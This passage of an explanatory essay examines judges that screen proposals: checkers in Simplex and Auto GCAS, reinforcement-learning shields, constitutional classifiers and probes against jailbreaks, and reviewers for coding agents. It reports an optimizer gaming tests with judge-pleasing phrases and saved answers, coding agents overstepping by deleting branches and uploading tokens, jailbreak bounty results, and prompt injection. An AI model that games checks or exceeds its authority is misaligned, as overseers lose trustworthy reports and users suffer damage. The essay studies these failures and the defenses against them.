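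The optimizer also learned to add phrases the judge rated highly to the agent's explanations. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. In other runs, agents found saved answers on the computer and scored 47 out of 47. They scored 68.1% in a sandbox without those files. A faulty test case exposed the cheating because it expected the agent to flag a harmless period as a serious violation, which no honest agent would do. Wahi now adds an impossible case to each test, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

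In the redesigned system, the model that proposes a change has no tools and can't apply the change itself. Each proposal goes through three stages:

1. Fixed checks limit the number of edits and new examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still asks for output in the right format.
2. A language model called the Teacher reviews the proposal.
3. If the Teacher approves, the system applies the change and reruns the tests. It reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

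The Teacher can reject a proposal that passed the fixed checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. It assesses what simple rules can't, such as whether a new instruction is generally useful or just fits one test case.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a proposal evidently wasn't enough to predict its effect. Running the tests was more informative but used far more tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes). In one run with full records, proposing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, and testing used about 45 million.

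The total of 13 probably overstates how much the checks helped. It includes the placeholder incident, which the gate had let through. Two more were rejections for adding too many examples, though the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the check did. Wahi also didn't run the system without the checks for comparison.

Rerunning the tests can't catch errors in the tests. A data error once labeled a contract that lacked required tax clauses as compliant. As a result, the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score. For some of the contract work, a language model also decides whether each answer passes, so a fixed rule makes the final decision from numbers based on a model's judgment.

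## Aircraft and vehicles: a simple checker overrides a complex controller

Wahi's system could reverse a change that lowered the pass rate, but nobody can reverse a crash, so a judge for aircraft or cars has to act before anything goes wrong. The judge can't simply block a command, because a moving vehicle needs some command at every moment. Safety engineers therefore add a third part, a backup controller that takes over when the judge rejects the proposer's command.

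### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The proposer is a high-performance controller that is too complicated to verify, and the backup is a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. The judge, or decision module, chooses which of the two is in control. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

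*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete items, and then check in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is full of bugs.

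Checking a steering command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The decision module therefore does the easier job of checking whether the backup could still recover after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new normal controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

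*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's, gives a rough argument for making the backup simple. It models the probability that a program runs for time *t* without failing as e^(−*kCt*/*E*), where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. If one complex program, built with the whole budget, runs for ten years on average before failing, its chance of getting through a year is 90%. If three teams split the budget to write three such programs that decide by majority vote, the chance falls to 83%. If the budget is split evenly between one complex program and a backup that is a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one keeps working is 99.6%. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that the switch between them never fails.

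### When the checker takes over

Let *x* be the current state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and *u* the proposer's command. *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state that a model predicts at the next check, and *R* is the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give this rule:

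- If *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, carry out *u*.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's command.

A vehicle that starts in *R* stays there however badly the proposer behaves, as long as the model is right. The decision module accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a state in *R*, and the backup by definition never leaves *R*.

An accident can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour.

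A car that can brake at *b* meters per second squared needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop from speed *v*. Its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. Suppose *b* is 8, the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, and a faulty controller keeps commanding the car to accelerate at 2 meters per second squared.

| | Speed | Distance to wall | Stopping distance | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
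| Now | 20.0 m/s | 30.00 m | 25.00 m | Yes |
| After one command | 20.2 m/s | 27.99 m | 25.50 m | Yes |
| After two commands | 20.4 m/s | 25.96 m | 26.01 m | No |

The checker accepts the first command. It rejects the second because it would leave the car 5 centimeters too little room to stop. The backup then brakes, and the car stops about 2.5 meters from the wall.

The checker also needs a rule for when to return control. If it did so as soon as the next command looked safe, the car might keep switching between braking and accelerating, which is uncomfortable and wears out parts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the checker wait until the backup has had time to stabilize the vehicle. Another solution is to replace the switch with a filter that changes each unsafe command as little as possible.

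For complicated vehicles, calculating *R* in advance may be impractical. The checker can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and accept the command only if the simulated vehicle stays safe until it reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill. Even an unverified program can suggest escape routes, because the checker tests each one. If no new route passes, the vehicle follows the last one that did.

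### Keeping fighter jets from hitting the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this design with a human pilot as the proposer. Pilots sometimes become disoriented or pass out during hard turns. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The F-16's backup is a single maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. Auto GCAS predicts the path this maneuver would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the ground, and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

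In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers were very concerned about false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up, losing all of its protection. The Air Force therefore ranked its requirements as "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third.

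A 1995 study to define interference had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS takes over less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment a crash can be avoided, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the takeover doesn't count as a nuisance. Pilots can also choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or switch the system off.

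*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after it entered service on F-16s in 2014, the latest in July 2020. Newer jets also have it. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one definite. Saves are hard to count because nobody can be sure what the pilot would have done. Calculating an error rate would also require counting the collisions the system failed to prevent and its unnecessary pull-ups.

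### Why only the checker needs the highest assurance

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the two parts the doer and the checker. The doer plans the car's route and movements, often with machine learning. The checker uses simpler, predictable software to keep the car within safe limits.

Engineers separate the doer from the checker because complicated software is extremely hard to prove safe. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens no more than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that long, so testing alone can't show that a controller meets the standard. If the checker can stop every dangerous command, a fault in the doer can make the car slow or annoying but not dangerous. Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker, the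 backup, and the sensors and brakes that both rely on. They can also update the doer without verifying the checker again.

Koopman tests such a design by imagining that the doer knows every detail of it and is trying to cause an accident. If the doer could succeed, it needs the highest assurance too. Many designs fail this test because the checker covers only some dangers, or because the doer can override it. Engineers may be tempted to allow overrides because simple checkers are cautious. For example, a checker that leaves a wide margin around obstacles may stop the car from entering an alley it could fit through. A more precise checker would solve this, but it would be more complicated and harder to verify.

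Auto GCAS can look up the terrain on a map, but a car's checker has to detect obstacles such as pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. If the checker gets this information from the doer, it will miss any pedestrian the doer misses. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues propose a small, verifiable monitor for this situation. The doer does the hard work of analyzing the scene and choosing an action, and the monitor only checks the result. Like proof checkers, this design relies on the verification gap.

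### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, the proposer learns by trial and error, and some errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a judge, called a shield, that protects the learner. Engineers write a safety rule, such as "the tank never overflows", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They also supply a simplified model of what could happen after each action.

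An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment. It finds the states from which the learner can always obey the rule, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the learner in those states. In effect, the algorithm calculates *R* automatically. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or let it choose an action and replace that action if it is unsafe.

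Shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test, and learned better in most. The main drawback is that someone has to supply the model.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically for simple grid games. In one game, the learner must reach a goal along a slippery cliff without sliding into lava. The shield calculates the lowest possible probability of ending up in the lava, and a threshold sets how strict the shield is. In another game, an adversary chases the learner. The shield assumes the worst about the adversary, so the learner can concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error. Unlike a city street, each game is a program with known rules, so the tool can generate a model of it.

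Training puts more optimization pressure on a shield than pilots put on Auto GCAS. If the shield's model wrongly classifies a dangerous shortcut as safe, the learner may learn to take it regularly.

### What the guarantee depends on

In the braking example, a wrong model can easily defeat the checker. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 meters per second squared. The checker still uses 8, so it intervenes at the same moment as before, and the car hits the wall at about 8.5 meters per second (31 km/h). A sensor that overstated the distance by 5 meters would cause a crash even on a dry road.

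The usual remedy is to plan for the worst conditions that engineers consider plausible. A checker that always assumed a wet road would prevent the first crash. But at 20 meters per second it would allow 33 meters for stopping instead of 25, so on dry roads it would often brake too early.

The checker also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup might fly in circles in a clear area instead. Even a car may be hit from behind if it brakes hard on a busy highway. A checker whose designers specified only the danger of hitting a wall would still brake.

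Finally, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the checker and the backup both run correctly in every control cycle, and an operating system crash can stop them. Sometimes it is safer for the checker to do nothing. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene when a system it relies on has failed, because an incorrect reading of which way is up could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

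### Extending the guarantee to general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, with three parts: a safety specification that describes how the system should behave, a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier that shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The result should be a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the braking example, the specification is "don't hit the wall", the world model is a few equations of motion, and the verifier compares two distances.

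The verifier may be the easiest part to extend, since proof checkers can already handle very long arguments. The specification and the world model are much harder. If a chatbot answers a chemistry question, for example, any harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where possible, it should include too many outcomes rather than too few.

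A cautious model of braking is fairly simple, because engineers can assume that the road is wet. A similarly cautious model of people would include someone who misuses almost any useful answer, so the verifier would approve very little. A less cautious model might leave out misuse that does happen. Some AI systems also lack a simple safe fallback. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an AI system that runs a power grid can't safely just stop.

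Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the way the system carries out its plans. This is a serious difficulty for guaranteed safe AI, although the survey doesn't respond to that proposal directly. Optimization pressure would make even rare errors in the world model matter more.

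*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that engineers can analyze formally. As an agent gained experience, it would improve its predictions and build a simpler, symbolic version of the model for a verifier to use. The paper cites earlier work that measured how much error such simplification introduces. These measurements could make a guarantee more realistic, but they would be least reliable in situations the agent had rarely met.

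## Classifiers that screen a chatbot's output

Nobody has precisely specified what makes an answer harmful, so a chatbot's judge usually has to learn from examples. Since a chatbot can safely decline to answer, the judge can simply allow or block each request or answer. Developers often use a classifier, an AI model that scores requests or answers for harmfulness and blocks those above a threshold.

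### Why refusal training isn't enough

Developers already train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. The same network then both writes answers and decides whether to give them, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get it to answer anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of automatically generated jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training a model on successful attacks didn't solve the problem, because in early experiments what it learned from attacks in ordinary text didn't reliably carry over to computer code. A separate classifier can block a dangerous answer that the chatbot fails to refuse.

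Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. A person without expertise who wants to build a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. The researchers illustrate this with a project of 50 steps. If an unguarded model gives someone a 95% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all 50 is 7.7%. Suppose classifiers let through the full answer 60% of the time and otherwise only half the detail, which gives a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about 2 in a million. People can retry a failed step, so the true benefit is probably much smaller, but a classifier that lets some information through may still be worth having.

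### From written rules to a classifier

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that describe which content is allowed and which isn't. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas aren't. The list of allowed topics is essential, because it teaches the classifier not to block everything that mentions chemicals. The developers then take four steps:

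1. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that fall under each rule.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and imitate known jailbreaks, to make the collection more varied.
3. The developers add harmless examples from contractors.
4. They train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers.

To cover a new danger, they change the rules and repeat the process.

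Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so a classifier that checked only finished answers would act too late. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. In 1.17% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts in a test, the system stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

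### A strict version and a usable one

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody submitted a method that got all ten forbidden questions answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

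This version was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success is weak evidence that a gate people would tolerate would also work. The experiment also needed a second judge, an automatic grader that decided whether each attack had worked. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited this grader rather than the classifiers, getting credit for answers of little practical use.

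For the second version, the team used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed topics and new thresholds. The success rate of the automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

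Unlike automatically generated attacks, human attackers adapt to the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo that February. The 339 people who got past at least the first of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. For five days, no one got answers to all eight questions. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack would have been, because its grader told participants right away whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

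In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with safeguards that Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as protection against catastrophic misuse.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the first system, which judged answers without their requests and so could miss harm that is clear only from the two together. "About two teaspoons" is harmless in reply to a question about baking but not to one about poisoning. The new exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request. It cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half but needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers.

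To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to a better one. A false alarm in the first stage costs only a little computing, so its threshold can be low. It also needs to be low, because the second stage never checks an exchange that the first stage misses. (Some coding agents have a similar two-stage filter for their actions.)

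In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the chatbot's activations. These are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The *a*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The score *z* is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm, 2 means 88% and −3 means 5%. The chatbot has to calculate its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The team estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

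Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would penalize the probe for giving that harmless beginning a low score. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe receives little penalty for giving a harmless beginning a low score but a large one for a confident false alarm. Averaging also keeps a single odd token from triggering the probe.

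When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% chance of harm. The result therefore depends on both stages, and a strongly positive score from one can outweigh a mildly negative score from the other.

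### Cheaper, and probably harder to get past

The team tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 and the system flagged about 5 (0.05%) for refusal. The table compares the final system with the earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

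| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts to find one | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which alone cut the compute for the two-classifier cascade's second stage to a third.

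The new design's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the old design's 0.073% in the table, and the two designs in between refused even less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, but it compares the new rate with the original 0.38%, which came from a different test with different rules.

Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, attackers would still find one vulnerability or none in that many attempts about 48% of the time. The evidence that judging whole exchanges helps is stronger. Attackers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three designs that do this, less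 than half the old system's rate, though the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

### A judge inside the proposer

The probe takes little compute because it reuses the chatbot's own processing, but this seems to conflict with keeping the probe independent of the chatbot. If the chatbot doesn't detect that a request is dangerous, its activations may contain no sign of danger, and the probe will miss it too.

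A chatbot that gives detailed instructions for a weapon presumably has some internal representation of what the instructions are for. A probe that reads the chatbot's activations can use that information even when the chatbot answers, while a smaller separate classifier may not interpret the exchange well enough to judge it. Anthropic also argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer.

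Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely different judges' scores agreed on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe is therefore useful as a second judge, but these comparisons are between judges, so they don't show how often the probe fails on the same exchanges as the chatbot.

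A probe also lacks some of the convenience of a separate classifier. It works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers need a new one for each new chatbot. It is effective partly because nobody trains the chatbot to get low scores from it. A chatbot trained that way might learn to change its activations while still giving the same harmful answers.

Other developers have reached similar designs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed a cascade in which probes monitor everything and pass uncertain cases to a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge. Consulting a language model on the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain led to fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone,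 though the margin of error was wide.

Anthropic now also has Claude judge its own conversations. After each answer, the system asks Claude for a short safety assessment, which helps determine what people review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, found that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another AI judge, these figures don't account for misuse that both missed. Still, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so even a judge with no independence from the proposer can be useful alongside other judges.

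*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a separate filter can't make a model safe. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters without access to a model's internals can't always distinguish harmful prompts and answers from harmless ones in a practical amount of time. This supports using information from inside the model, as a probe does. But the result concerns the worst case, and doesn't establish how hard it is to get past a particular filter.

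### Why most flagged exchanges are harmless

Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. For 10 million exchanges, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flagged exchanges, or about 2%, are harmful. Catching every harmful exchange would barely change that share, but cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise it to 16%.

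The true share of harmful exchanges is hard to measure, but an accident at Anthropic gives some idea of how low it can be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that an internal setting disabled both the blocking and the logging on the company's platforms for human feedback for eleven months. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the 133 million exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% would have flagged about 66,000 harmless exchanges in the same traffic. (Contractors may behave differently from the public, and Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful exchanges.)

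How strict a gate should be depends on what happens to the harmless exchanges it flags. When the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 flag a biology question, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Opus 5's role resembles that of the backup controller in a Simplex design. This fallback let Anthropic release Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and loosen the gate later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier cut the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. The gate still blocks professional research in areas such as virology, where the same question can come from a vaccine developer or an attacker.

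Banning an account is more serious than refusing an answer, so a single flag is weak grounds for a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. These figures don't give the overall error rate, because most banned users didn't appeal.

### Users who adapt

The pressure to find answers that the classifiers miss comes from users who want a forbidden answer, not from the chatbot. These users try again after each refusal and may share what works.

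This pressure is limited because finding a serious vulnerability in the newer systems typically took skilled people dozens of hours, and a successful attack may also make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kinds that got past the older classifiers. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other cut it to 49%. An attacker without expertise might not notice that the answers had become less accurate.

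Anthropic can also investigate and ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Misuse spread over many requests that each look harmless is harder to notice, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate system for detecting it.

Finally, developers can update the classifiers, so an attack may stop working soon after they learn of it. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If developers made the classifier stricter after each new attack, it would flag more and more harmless requests,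 so they also have to keep improving its accuracy.

Automation could make attacks much easier. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic has also automated its own search, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward program combined. An attacker with a similar tool would have to run it through accounts that Anthropic can ban, while Anthropic can test its own classifiers as often as it likes.

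## Reviewers that approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent can do damage more directly than a chatbot whose harmful answer gets past a classifier, because the agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, often for hours at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its agent, Claude Code. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database.

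In each case the agent was trying to finish its task and went further than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior. Agents can also make honest mistakes about what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Anthropic also considers models that pursue their own goals, but said when it released auto mode that it didn't see this in practice.

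Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used to ask the user to approve any action that their rules didn't already allow. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a second model that answers in the user's place.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve hundreds of commands stop reading them closely. This is approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect judge would approve nearly all of them too. A better clue is that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, but only 3% of individual requests. (People may also reject a plan because they would simply prefer a different one.)

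Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python".

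A gate that prompts users too often may therefore protect nobody. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system similarly worried that pilots might switch it off after one unnecessary pull-up.

### Which actions reach the judge

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a research preview, available at first only on the Team plan. In August it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

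Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how auto mode handles each action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can forbid a command, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. The agent may read files, and edit files in the project folder, without review. The main exceptions are sensitive files, such as those that hold Claude Code's own settings.
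3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from review because reviewing them would slow routine coding and users can check the changes later through version control.

The classifier is a language model with written instructions. By default it runs on Claude Sonnet 5, even when the agent runs on a stronger model such as Claude Opus 5. Like the cascades that screen chatbot answers, it has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

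OpenAI's Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, starts from a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that a program can use. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer, a separate Codex agent, judges only requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
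| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The sandbox handles the other 93% of actions with fixed limits, so nobody has to predict whether each one is dangerous.

Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for using a separate reviewer. Training has optimized the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A reviewer that only approves or denies actions is also easier to test and improve.

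Both judges check whether the user authorized an action as well as whether it is dangerous. Deleting a branch, for example, is fine if the user asked for it. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Auto-review approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them.

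### Why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, the user's file of standing instructions and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the commands' output and everything the agent wrote to explain the commands.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve an action it shouldn't. An agent might write that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that a file definitely belongs to the agent. Lean's kernel similarly ignores the comments in a proof, so they can't affect whether it accepts the proof.

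Results can contain prompt injections. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to some address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never reads the page, but it can still tell that the command would send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned. (The agent does read the page, so a separate program scans results first and adds a warning to suspicious ones.)

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier different inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

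Hiding results from the classifier prevents it from checking facts the agent has looked up. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. It also can't confirm that the job belongs to the user.

Sometimes the agent can supply information the classifier lacks. Auto mode blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value came from an earlier result. The agent can then resubmit the command with the folder's actual path, which the classifier can easily check against its other rules.

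Claude Code now also collects some facts itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether any unsaved work exists and tells the classifier. Before the agent sends code to a repository, Claude Code checks whether the repository is public. These facts help the classifier without exposing it to the agent's arguments.

Delegation causes a similar problem. When an agent gives part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives the request as if a user had written it, so everything in the request looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the request before the second agent starts, each action the agent takes, and the agent's whole history at the end.

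By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant results, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job, but it may also read a persuasive excuse or a planted instruction. Anthropic's tests favor hiding the agent's messages and results, but they used a small set of overeager actions and Anthropic's own classifier, so the findings could differ for a reviewer that can investigate.

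### How often the judges are wrong

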